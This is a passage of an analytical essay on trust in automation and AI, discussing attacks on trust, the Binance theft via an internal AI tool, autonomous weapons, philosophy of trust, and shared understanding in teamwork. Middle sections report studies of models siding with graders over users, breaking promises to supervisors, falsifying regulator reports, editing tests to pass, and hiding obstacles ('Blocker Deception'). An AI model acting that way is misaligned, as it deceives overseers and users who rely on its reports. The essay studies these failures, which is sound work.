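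The passengers did, however, feel less safe after the ransom demand than after the route change. They also had less confidence that the service would protect their data and were less willing to use it again. A passenger could take an unexplained route change for a bug or a detour, but a ransom demand makes it clear that somebody means harm. Hostile intent might therefore matter more to people's judgments about safety, privacy and future use than to their trust ratings. But the two incidents also differed in how disruptive they were, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of intent. Most of the passengers were under 31, and the researchers recorded only what the passengers said, not what they did.

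An attacker may also want people to stop trusting a system that works. Hoffman and colleagues quote someone in the Air Force who worried that hackers might "cause me to lose faith in the networks". In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether the timing of errors affects how much faith people lose. They asked 225 people online to identify birds in photographs with advice from an AI that was normally 96% accurate. The researchers made the AI give each person wrong answers for five of the first 16 birds. For some participants, these five pictures were random, and for others they were pictures on which people tend to feel sure of their own answer. The AI was right about all of the next ten birds.

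Participants who had seen the AI fail on pictures they felt sure about agreed with it less often afterwards. The effect was small, and the timing of the errors accounted for about 2% of the variation. The effect on trust was even smaller and only marginally significant. It made no detectable difference whether the AI's wrong answers were random or as implausible as possible.

Even the result for reliance is weaker than it looks, because Lu and colleagues counted every final answer that matched the AI's as reliance, including answers people had already reached alone. When they looked only at how often people switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it, they found no significant difference.

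The participants had no reason to suspect an attack, so the experiment provides little evidence about suspicion. They saw the AI make mistakes on easy pictures and reacted like the people in Madhavan and colleagues' experiments. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students also treated a secretly hostile AI assistant much as they might have treated an incompetent one. They gave its answers less weight in a trivia game as its failures mounted.

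In these experiments, visible misbehaviour can explain most of the loss of trust. Knowing about an attack appears to affect what people do next more than how much they trust the system. Pilots who think an instrument has broken will look for a working one, but if they think somebody has tampered with it, they have reason to doubt the others as well.

### The cost of suspicion and the cost of missing an attack

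How suspicious an operator should be depends on what suspicion costs. Suppose an operator can stop the system and inspect it for $10,000, and the inspection always finds and removes a compromise. Inspection is worthwhile if the probability of compromise multiplied by the cost of an attack is more than $10,000. With the detector described earlier, the operator should inspect in these cases:

| What the operator knows | Inspect if an attack would cost more than |
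|---|---|
| The detector has given an alert | $65,000 |
| There is no detector | $1 million |
| The detector is silent | $9.4 million |

An operator with a lot at stake should therefore act on alerts even when 85% of them are false. This is consistent with well-calibrated trust, because the operator can believe that the system is probably sound and still inspect it.

A warning can do harm if the operator has no good way to check it. The Munich results illustrate this, although the numbers are so small that the calculation is only an example. Suppose a detector's alert has a 15% chance of being right, and the controller must decide whether to pass it on to the pilot. If the controller says nothing, the pilot will turn correctly about 91% of the time, because there is usually no attack. If the controller gives the vague warning from the experiment, that falls to 72%. Passing on the alert would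 be worthwhile only if a wrong turn during an attack were at least five times as harmful as a wrong turn at any other time, or if the chance of an attack were close to 50%.

No pilot experienced more than one false alarm, and Gontar and colleagues expect that repeated ones would have reduced trust. Operators may manage the extra work of distrusting a system after one alarm but not after ten. An attacker could exploit this by setting off false alarms so that people abandon a working system or learn to ignore the detector.

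Operators can reduce these drawbacks by withdrawing trust from only part of a system. Hoffman and colleagues use the term "circumscribed trust" for accepting an automated system's actions as correct for the time being, or for one class of functions. This is one answer to their question about how work can continue on a network that somebody may have corrupted. For example, a pilot who doubts a radio beacon can still use the altimeter and look out of the window. But operators need some idea of what the attacker has reached, and the pilots in the experiment said they lacked this.

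Some precautions do not depend on suspicion. An operator who always confirms large payments by telephone gets some protection from a dormant compromise without having to notice it. Such precautions take a little extra effort each time, but they work even when there is no alert or visible fault, which is when suspicion is least likely to help.

### The theft from Binance

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denied it. Binance's own report, summarised in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), describes five months of preparation.

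In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's cryptocurrency wallets downloaded a developer tool that somebody had tampered with. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the engineer had been trying to install a popular AI coding tool and clicked on a malicious advertisement. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. But by then the attackers had learned what the engineer did and who the engineer's colleagues were.

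In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer, and the coding test for the interview contained malicious software. On October 20 they used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. They carried out the theft nine days later. By November 3, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets.

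Replacing the computer would have solved the problem if the tool downloaded in June had only had a bug. But the infection was also evidence that someone was interested in the wallet team, and replacing the computer did not weaken that evidence. If it raised the probability that a colleague's computer was compromised from 1% to 10%, an alert from the detector described earlier would have meant a 67% chance of a real intrusion instead of 15%.

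This is easier to see in hindsight. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats during the year, so an infection that its staff found and removed may have looked like a routine success. Treating every threat as the start of a larger campaign would have been expensive. But with $6.3 billion at stake, removing even a 0.1% chance of such a theft would be worth about $6 million.

Ori Segal, who heads a company that sells software for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the internal AI tool was the only new element of the hack. Segal describes the other steps as classic methods that needed no AI. Security experts had long asked what attackers could do with their own AI models, but few had asked about the AI tools that victims already use.

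Operators of AI tools can easily mistake correct outputs for a sign that the system hasn't been compromised. An AI tool can work exactly as its designers intended and still help an intruder who has gained access to it. An operator who checked only whether its outputs were correct might find nothing wrong, because the problem would be who was using it and for what.

Segal doubts that employees can learn to recognise a fake interview, because real coding interviews also ask people to download and run unfamiliar software. Segal instead advises running such software only on a disposable virtual machine (a temporary computer simulated in software), which offers protection even if no one notices anything odd.

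Segal also points out that an employee who does become suspicious after a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to having looked for another job on a company laptop. There is no evidence that this happened at Binance. But even a false alarm would require that admission, as well as time for an investigation. Segal recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake.

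## Can a machine be trusted for its motives and principles?

An intruder who takes over a system makes it serve someone else's ends, but a system that nobody has tampered with may also serve ends other than the operator's. Suppose a shopping assistant describes every product accurately, has no bugs, and has never been hacked, but recommends whichever suitable product pays the retailer the most. The customer may hold all three beliefs of narrow trust, and all may be true, even though the assistant is not working for the customer.

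We would hold this against a human shop assistant. In the terms Mayer and colleagues use for trust between people, such an assistant has ability but lacks benevolence, and also lacks integrity if they hide the commission. Critics object that narrow trust leaves out both benevolence and integrity. A defender can fairly answer that a recommendation is correct only if it is the best one for the customer, so the first belief was false. But this answer makes "correct" depend on whose goals count, which is the question the critics wanted to raise.

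### Why soldiers trust rifles and comrades differently

Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, raise a similar problem about autonomous weapons. Slides for a talk of theirs, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, describe the weapons they have in mind. These can identify, select and attack targets without an operator, respond to changes in their surroundings, and make plans that go beyond an immediate goal. The argument runs as follows:

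1. Soldiers can trust equipment if it is predictable and reliable. They need to know what a rifle will do, and the question of why it does it has only a mechanical answer.
2. Soldiers need more from one another, because battle produces situations that training did not cover. They can't know from experience what a comrade will do in a new situation, but they can work it out if they know the comrade's values, beliefs and dispositions.
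3. An autonomous weapon adapts to new situations, so soldiers cannot predict it as they predict a rifle.
4. They would therefore have to trust it as they trust a comrade, by knowing why it acts.
5. But the weapon may have nothing like human reasons, and the way armed forces buy, train with and deploy weapons gives soldiers no chance to learn what it has instead.
6. So soldiers currently have no way to develop the trust they need.

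Roff and Danks call the result paradoxical, because giving a weapon more autonomy makes it harder to trust.

The third step is open to challenge because it depends on what soldiers need to predict. In an Increment interview, *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of a robot ordered to clear a room of hostile forces. The person who gives the order doesn't know how the robot will move through the room or whom it will classify as hostile. Not knowing its path may be harmless, just as a taxi passenger doesn't need to know which lane the driver will choose, but it is a serious problem not to know whom the robot will attack. Developers can reduce that problem by testing the robot in many rooms.

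However, testing helps only with situations like the ones in the tests. Suppose the tests represent 95% of the situations a unit will meet, and the robot identifies people correctly 99.9% of the time in those. Its overall error rate will be 0.1% if it does equally well in the other 5%, but about 2.1% if it is right only 60% of the time there. In the second case, nearly all the errors will come from situations nobody tested. Enemies also have a strong reason to create such situations, and Danks expects them to look for ways to trick a weapon's perception without touching its software, much as pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a driverless car read it as a speed limit sign.

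A person can know why a partner acts without expecting goodwill. A soldier, for example, may understand an enemy commander's values well enough to predict an ambush. Roff and Danks argue that motives and principles matter because they help a soldier predict behaviour in situations for which there is no record. Richer trust is therefore partly a means to narrow trust, since it supports the belief that outputs will be correct in untried cases.

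Roff and Danks propose three changes that armed forces could combine. A specialist could handle the weapon and get to know it, much as a dog handler knows a dog. The whole unit could train with it in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Armed forces could also develop and buy weapons differently, so that everyone involved understands what the weapons are and how to use them.

The comparison with dogs suggests that the fifth step is less of an obstacle than it seems. A handler can learn what excites or frightens a dog, and when it is likely to disobey, without assuming that it reasons like a soldier. It might likewise be enough to know how a weapon tends to behave in given conditions. But a software update could change those tendencies overnight, and the handler would then have to learn them again.

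### Trust and mere reliance

*Trust and Antitrust* (1986), by the philosopher Annette Baier, gives an influential account of how trust differs from reliance. For Baier, to trust someone is to depend on their goodwill, and so to accept that they could do harm without expecting them to. Suppose somebody has poisoned food in the local shop, but people have nowhere else to buy it. They can rely on security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper to take precautions to protect profits. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also count on the shopkeeper to want them unharmed. On this account, a handler who knew a weapon perfectly would still only rely on it, because a weapon has no goodwill.

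When things go wrong, people who trust someone can be betrayed, while people who merely rely on something can only be disappointed. The neighbours of the philosopher Immanuel Kant used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them or even let them down. By this test, the officers of the Royal Majesty merely relied on their GPS receiver, as Kant's neighbours relied on him.

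Some critics argue that it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI at all, because trust has a moral element and current AI systems have neither intentions nor moral agency. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, describes this view. It also cites Joanna Bryson, who argues that nobody needs to trust AI, because engineers can build it so that humans answer for its failures.

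If the dispute is only about the word "trust", settling it would change little. Lee and See's definition of trust covers much of what Baier would call reliance, and the experimental findings on reliability, bugs and attacks would still hold if researchers had written "confidence" instead.

But Baier also notes that people who trust someone with something usually leave them some discretion in looking after it. That discretion matters when something unforeseen happens. A well-meaning navigator who noticed that the Royal Majesty's GPS had lost its signal would have told the bridge without being told to, but the autopilot kept steering. A user who counts on a machine as they would on a well-meaning person may expect such initiative and not get it.

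Goodwill doesn't guarantee good use of discretion. Baier describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. The babysitter may mean well, but the parents did not hand over decisions about the decor. In a later lecture, *Trust*, Baier says that trust usually includes a belief in both goodwill and competence. On this account, narrow trust in a machine lacks the belief in goodwill found in trust between people, but the belief in competence that it does include is still necessary.

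### Do purpose and process amount to goodwill and integrity?

Lee and See match a machine's purpose to benevolence and its process to integrity, which offers a way to restore these missing grounds for trust. But each match fails in some cases.

| Ground for trusting a person | Its counterpart in automation | A case with the second but not the first |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence: the other party's motives fit the truster's | Purpose: people are using the automation as its designers intended | The shopping assistant does what its designers built it to do, which is to earn commission |
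| Integrity: the other party follows principles the truster accepts | Process: the algorithms suit the situation and the operator's goals | A lending program predicts defaults accurately by using applicants' ethnicity, which the loan officer thinks is wrong |

The match between purpose and benevolence also fails in the other direction. Designers may care deeply about the people who use a medical device, but a hospital may use it outside its purpose, on patients for whom they never intended it.

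Lee and See define benevolence more loosely than Mayer and colleagues, who rule out self-interested motives. Lee and See ask only how far the other party's motives align with the truster's. Designers who want only to sell a reliable pump controller profit when the operator's plant runs well, so they may meet the looser definition without necessarily meeting the stricter one.

The correspondence is more useful as a guide to what operators should know about a system. Operators can infer one kind of information from another. For example, someone who has seen only a pump controller's performance can guess how it works, and someone who knows what it was built for can guess how it will perform under new conditions. Lee and See argue that trust with several grounds is more stable than trust with only one. They cite research on couples, which found that trust based on understanding a partner's motives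 is less fragile than trust based only on the partner's reliable behaviour. This is at best indirect evidence about machines, but it is consistent with Roff and Danks's claim that past performance is a poor guide when conditions change.

Lee and See concede that the most central elements of trust between people, such as loyalty, benevolence and shared values, depend on intentions, which automation lacks, but they respond that automation "embodies the intentionality of the designers". They add that people may credit sophisticated machines with motives, especially machines that speak. Whether these impressions are true is a separate question from whether they change how people use automation.

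They also concede that trust between people is mutual in a way that trust in automation is not. Each person knows something of the other's behaviour, intentions and trust. Someone may behave well because they know another person is depending on them, or because they hope for a favour in return, but a pump controller works the same way whether or not the operator trusts it.

An experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, which Lee and See describe, suggests that this difference affects operators. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some thought they were handing it to an automatic controller and others to another person, but the same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants who thought their partner was human delegated more when they believed others saw them as less trustworthy. That belief had no such effect on participants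 who knew their partner was a machine, and their decisions to delegate followed their trust more closely.

One possible explanation is that operators think they share responsibility with a human partner but bear it alone with a machine. They would then have reason to treat the two differently even if both performed equally well. Some AI systems now respond to a user's trust in a limited way. For example, Srinivasan and Thomason programmed an assistant to change its display when trust was too low or too high. But the assistant only reacts to a rating, which does not show that it has any stake in being worthy of that trust.

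### Does goodwill belong only to people and institutions?

A defender of narrow trust can accept all these differences and still argue that looking for goodwill in a machine is a category mistake, like asking whether a bridge is loyal. On this view, goodwill belongs to the people who design, sell and operate the machine, and to the institutions that oversee them, so a customer who suspects the shopping assistant should ask how the retailer earns its money.

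Balis and O'Neill take a similar approach to military AI. They define trust in AI as certain expectations about how it will behave, "without reference to intentionality or morality" on its part. They do so because people already use the word this way, and because public acceptance of AI depends on trust, regardless of what philosophers call it.

Their definition of trust covers more than a belief in correct outputs. They argue that commanders and operators also need to trust the purpose a force uses the AI for, the data that goes into it, the process that turns inputs into outputs, and the organisation around it. They consider the organisation the hardest of these and arguably the most important. They also suggest that in mature applications, people will most likely trust both the system and its provider. This fits their remark that trust requires the possibility of betrayal, because if a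 system has no motives, any betrayal must come from the people behind it.

The reply focuses on people who can answer questions and face consequences. Danks points out that in Western militaries, the person who deploys an autonomous weapon will be responsible if something goes wrong, so militaries have good reason not to use weapons they don't trust. In Baier's terms, though, counting on this means relying on fear of blame rather than on goodwill. A commander's fear of blame also doesn't ensure that the manufacturer was careful.

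The reply also assumes that a machine carries out its designers' intentions. This is plausible for a pump controller whose rules engineers write line by line. If the controller does something they did not intend, they have made a mistake they can look for in the code. The assumption is less plausible for AI models that acquire their behaviour in training, because well-meaning developers can end up with a model that tends to do something they would never have chosen. An operator who rightly trusts the developers could then still be wrong about the model. Balis and O'Neill wrote in 2022 and limited their paper to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks.

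### Whose preferences does a model follow?

Developers train many AI models partly by reinforcement learning. An automated grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader only approximates what developers want. On a programming task, for instance, it may check only whether the code passes certain tests. A model may therefore learn to do whatever graders reward, even when users or developers would prefer something else.

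A record of good behaviour cannot rule out that a model is following the grader rather than the developers, for the same reason that it cannot rule out a dormant compromise. A model following either one behaves the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore created conflicts between what the grader rewards and what the developers want.

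The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded single quotation marks in code while users preferred double ones, and the other copy's documents said the opposite. Both kinds of mark work equally well, so if each copy tended to use the kind that its own documents said the grader rewarded, the model was following the grader over users.

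Højmark and colleagues used documents to describe the conflict, rather than simply stating it in a prompt, because a capable model may recognise a test. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a visible conflict between the grader and the user as a test, and wrote the code the user wanted. The documents also had to mention both parties. In earlier trials where they described only one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership inferred that the leadership must agree with the European legal requirements described in the documents.

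To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four main coding tests, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way.

They then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. Results changed much less between snapshots when the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader.

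In a test of something more important than quotation marks, the researchers had the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, which it then needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Documents say the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished |
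|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | 40% | 24% |
| Late snapshot | 87% | 9% |

When the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task, the odds of a broken promise were nearly 70 times as high for the late snapshot and about twice as high for the early one. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

The late snapshot already broke promises at a rate close to 87% before it saw the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. Documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty lowered the rate to 9%, and an operator who saw only the resulting version would have found it fairly honest. But we usually say that people have integrity if they keep their promises even when they would gain by breaking them, and the late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what its documents said would be rewarded.

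### What such tests can show

This evidence weakens the claim that asking about a machine's principles is always a category mistake. A test can at least partly show whether a model keeps its promises when the grader rewards breaking them, without assuming that the model feels or intends anything. Investigating the developers' goodwill will not answer that question, because it is about the model. Højmark and colleagues write of changing a model's "beliefs", but their result depends only on the fact that different documents led to different behaviour.

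The same fact limits what the test can show about motives. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might follow the grader as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its own behaviour, and that their definition covers both. A model that consistently sided with users would have shown a disposition that makes it safer for users to depend on it, but not goodwill in Baier's sense.

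A defender of narrow trust could therefore reasonably classify the result as a bug, since a tendency to follow the grader over the developers is an unintentional fault that can make outputs wrong. But an ordinary coding error does not depend on how anyone scores the result, whereas a model that follows graders may behave well in exactly the tests meant to reveal its faults. In this respect, the fault is more like a compromise by an attacker who knows about the tests, although no attacker is involved.

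The results come from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the snapshots were never products. Training on invented documents may also have changed the model in ways the researchers did not intend, and something they did not test might influence it more than the grader does. Some further evidence comes from two other models, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained on coding tasks in a way that led them to cheat by editing the tests. On one of the style choices, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other.

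### Stated values and tested dispositions

Developers also publish the principles they want their models to follow. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Roff and Danks were thinking of the same kind of situation when they argued that soldiers must know why a weapon acts.

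Several of the values in OpenAI's Model Spec resemble the grounds that critics say narrow trust leaves out. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Honesty in this sense is close to integrity, and such care would be part of benevolence in a person.

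OpenAI's Model Spec warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). OpenAI wants the model to point out consequences a user may have overlooked, then leave the decision to the user. It also wants models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown.

In Lee and See's terms, the Spec is information about purpose. It describes what the designers intended, but the models may not behave as intended. According to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. The o3 snapshots came from an older model without safety training, so they are not evidence about how well the new Spec works, but they do show why people should not infer a model's dispositions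 from its developer's stated values.

OpenAI also tests whether its models comply with the Spec. Its alignment blog describes a set of test prompts that researchers wrote with help from models such as GPT-5. At least one researcher reviewed each prompt by hand, and a grader model decides whether each answer complies. Such a test can reveal many failures, but a model that has learned to please graders might pass it and behave differently elsewhere. According to a rule that Mowshowitz quotes from the Spec, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. To find out whether a model follows that rule, researchers need tests like those of Højmark and colleagues, which compare how a model acts when different behaviours appear to be rewarded.

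Even a model that followed the Spec perfectly would not always put the user first. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A retailer that built a shopping assistant on such a model could presumably tell it to favour certain products, as long as it did not deceive customers. To judge whether the assistant's recommendations serve them, customers would have to consider the retailer's motives as well as the model's dispositions.

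## What does shared understanding add between partners?

A partner can be competent, honest and well-meaning but still cause trouble because one of you knows something the other doesn't. Shared understanding means that partners have similar enough pictures of their goals, roles and current situation, and that each knows the other does. An operator can understand a machine very well without sharing any understanding with it, because the machine may have no information about what the operator knows or wants.

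### Understanding a railway signalling system

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied how well British railway signallers felt they understood Automated Route Setting (ARS), a system they used every day. ARS can run every timetabled train when the railway is operating normally. It sets routes from the timetable and determines which late trains get priority, but it does not show which route it will set next. Signallers monitor ARS and can set a route before it does, or switch it off for one section of track.

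The researchers observed 21 signallers, three of them twice, for 90 minutes at a time, and recorded what each was doing every five seconds. All had used ARS for at least five years. On average they spent 48% of the time just monitoring and 9% intervening, though the share spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%. Each signaller also rated 19 statements about ARS.

Balfe and colleagues compared eight signallers who intervened relatively little with five who intervened a lot, ranking each against others at the same workstation. The groups' answers differed significantly on seven statements. Signallers who intervened less were more likely to agree that they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions, that it gave information about what it intended to do, and that they trusted it. The groups also differed on one statement about reliability, but on none of the three about competence.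 Balfe and colleagues suggest that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The signallers all agreed that ARS performed well in normal conditions, and they rated its performance during disruptions poorly. A belief that everyone shares cannot explain why some people intervene more than others, but it may still greatly affect how often they all intervene. If ARS began making bad decisions on ordinary days, every signaller would presumably intervene more.

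The comparison also involved only 13 people, and how much a signaller intervened could vary from day to day. One man intervened far more on one day than on another at the same workstation, although trains reportedly ran smoothly on both. The signallers rated their own understanding of ARS and nobody tested it, so those who trusted the system may have assumed that they understood it.

Even a signaller who understood ARS perfectly would not share an understanding with it, as two human signallers can with each other. Suppose a signaller holds a train back because of a phone call about a problem further down the line. A colleague at the next desk could ask why and change their own plans. ARS works from the timetable, so the signaller has to work around it.

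### Common ground and the basic compact

People in conversation keep checking that they have been understood, often with just a nod. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, call this grounding, because it makes what someone has said part of the speakers' common ground. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, apply the idea to work and define common ground as the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that support actions that depend on one another. Partners don't need to know all the same things, but they do need to notice when their understanding diverges and repair it.

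Partners can count on such repairs only if each has committed to making them. Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, call this commitment the basic compact. It is an agreement, usually unspoken, to work together, give up some short-term goals for the joint activity, correct mistaken assumptions, and tell the others before dropping out. They add that partners must be able to predict and redirect one another.

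For example, suppose Bob does not know the way home from a party, and Alice agrees to let him follow her car. She now has to avoid clever shortcuts and not race through lights. If Bob recognises his neighbourhood and turns off without signalling, Alice may circle back to look for him. If somebody else had arranged the convoy, Bob might not be sure that Alice knew about it, and he might give up when she took a side street. In each case, both could be excellent drivers who mean well.

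Klein and colleagues describe a failure they have seen repeatedly. Partner A wrongly believes that partner B knows something. B doesn't realize they are supposed to know it, so they don't ask, and A takes their silence as confirmation.

This happened within the researchers' own circle. Gary had given a talk in Scotland and asked an associate, Veronica, to send the presentation to Dave, who was going to repeat it in Vienna. Veronica sent the slides, but Gary had also meant a separate file of handouts for an exercise, which Dave had never heard of. Dave truthfully confirmed that he had received the presentation, meaning the slides. Gary discovered that the handouts were missing only because he stopped by the day before Dave left.

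Machines can produce the same failure. In a flight simulation that Klein and colleagues describe, pilots programmed a descent with altitude limits at several points. Air traffic control then changed the runway, and when the pilots entered the new one, the software deleted the limits, although they still applied. The only sign was that two indications vanished from the displays. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the other 14 could not recover before the aircraft broke a limit.

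A human copilot would have known that the limits still mattered. The software worked as its designers intended, so this was not a bug in the usual sense. One-way understanding would have been enough here, because a pilot who knew the software well could have re-entered the limits. But relying on it leaves the correction entirely to the pilot, who has to remember a quirk of the software at a busy moment.

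### Correct work with a missing file

Suppose an analyst asks an AI agent to add up last year's customer complaints from a folder of monthly files, but somebody has moved the October file. The agent adds up the other 11 and correctly reports that the files in the folder contain 4,180 complaints. If October was an average month, though, the total for the year was about 4,560, and the analyst will give the board a figure that is 8% too low.

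All three beliefs of narrow trust seem to be true in this case. A defender of narrow trust can object that the analyst wanted a total for the year, so the output was wrong. That reply worked for the shopping assistant, where "correct" depended on whose goals counted. But here the analyst and the agent share a goal, and whether the report is good enough depends on what the analyst already knows. If the analyst had moved the October file on purpose, the same sentence would be a complete and accurate answer.

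So checking the report against the files can't show whether it is adequate. The agent has the information that a file is missing, and the analyst knows how much that matters. One of them has to tell the other, and only the agent can detect that there is something to tell.

A change of goal causes a similar problem. Suppose the agent is working when an inbox it can read receives an email saying that the board now wants only complaints about products still on sale. An agent that finishes the original job perfectly has done what the analyst asked, but a good colleague would mention the email and ask which total the analyst wants.

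AI developers now test for failures like the missing file. OpenAI reported that two models it released in November 2026 more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, in two of its tests. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added to Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The new models also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so an agent's conduct can evidently improve even as it becomes less likely to report what it could not do.

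OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". If a model hides an obstacle to look successful, it is partly failing in integrity. But the analyst needs to know about the gap, whether the agent is hiding it or has failed to treat it as important. Without that information, the analyst would present the same wrong figure in both cases.

The instructions helped, which suggests that the models could often report obstacles but did not do so by default. Between people, the duty to report is usually an unspoken part of the compact, and few managers tell an experienced assistant to mention missing files. OpenAI's fix makes that duty explicit. Organisations with high staff turnover do something similar when they replace shared experience with written procedures, as Klein, Woods and colleagues observe. Written rules work best for obstacles that somebody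 has foreseen. An instruction to report missing files might not lead an agent to mention that a file is two years out of date.

Reducing omissions without eliminating them can also make the remaining ones easier to miss. Suppose an agent lacks something important in five of every 100 tasks. If it never reports this, the user soon learns to check everything. If it reports four of the five, the user can deal with those at once, but one of the 96 tasks without a report still has a hidden gap. A user who has come to treat silence as an all-clear will miss it, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did when no alarm sounded.

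### Observing, predicting and directing

Johnson and Bradshaw analyse joint work in terms of interdependence, the ways each party's work depends on the other's. They argue that designers should ask what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already argued that designers must build in observability and directability from the start. The table applies Johnson and Bradshaw's questions to the analyst and the agent.

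| | What the analyst needs | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | To see which files the agent used and where it got stuck | To detect that the analyst's instructions or files have changed |
| Predict | To know whether the agent will stop, ask or carry on when a file is missing | To anticipate that the analyst will present the total as a figure for the whole year |
| Direct | To tell the agent to wait for the October file or to estimate it | To ask for the file, or to get the analyst to choose between two totals |

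Research on trust in automation mostly concerns the middle column. The right-hand column also requires the agent to have some model of the analyst. In particular, the agent may have to judge when it can depend on the analyst to notice a problem. Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues (2024), in *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork*, call such a judgment "artificial trust". A machine would have to infer a person's ability and willingness from visible behaviour, and could trust that person too much or too little. Centeio Jorge and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet successfully tested the available methods for estimating people's trustworthiness while interacting with them.

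In 2004, the two Klein papers took a pessimistic view of the right-hand column. They argued that no current or near-term automation could enter fully into a basic compact, and that at best it could be a partner like a young child, who takes things literally and misses nuance. Some of this is out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in routine gaps from context, asks questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user's input on consequential decisions. An agent that did this reliably would ask about the October file.

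Even a highly capable system may not reliably understand what its user wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that the later GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one critic's judgment, based partly on other users' reactions, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also conceded that the company had more to do to make the new models "nice to work with". Skill at a task and skill at working on it with a partner seem to be separate abilities, so improving one does not guarantee improving the other.

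Partners can communicate too much, because every signal takes time to send and to read. Users would soon learn to ignore an agent that stopped to report each trivial obstacle. An alarm with a fixed threshold does not solve this well, because it will often go off too early to be useful or too late to help. Klein, Woods and colleagues give the example of an autopilot that compensates for ice building up on one wing. The aircraft flies level, so the crew see nothing wrong until the autopilot is near the limit of what it can correct, and then they have to take over a badly unbalanced aircraft.

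People can also misjudge what their partners know, even when both speak the same language fluently. Klein and colleagues recount another simulation with a fuel leak in one wing. The captain asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" He said no because he was managing to keep the plane level, though it was hard work, and he assumed that the others knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were really losing fuel.

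### Responsiveness as well as calibration

If an operator and a machine have to keep adjusting to each other, trusting the machine exactly as much as it deserves may not be enough. Chiou and Lee argued in 2021 that designers should also aim for responsivity, the degree to which automation adapts to the person and the situation. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report from the US National Academies, draws heavily on their proposal.

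Chiou and Lee point out that experiments conflict over whether calibrated trust improves performance. One reason is that calibration sometimes makes no difference. Suppose an operator and an aid, each working on their own, would give the same answers in 100 cases, and 80 of those answers are right. The operator will get 80 right whether they always follow the aid or never do.

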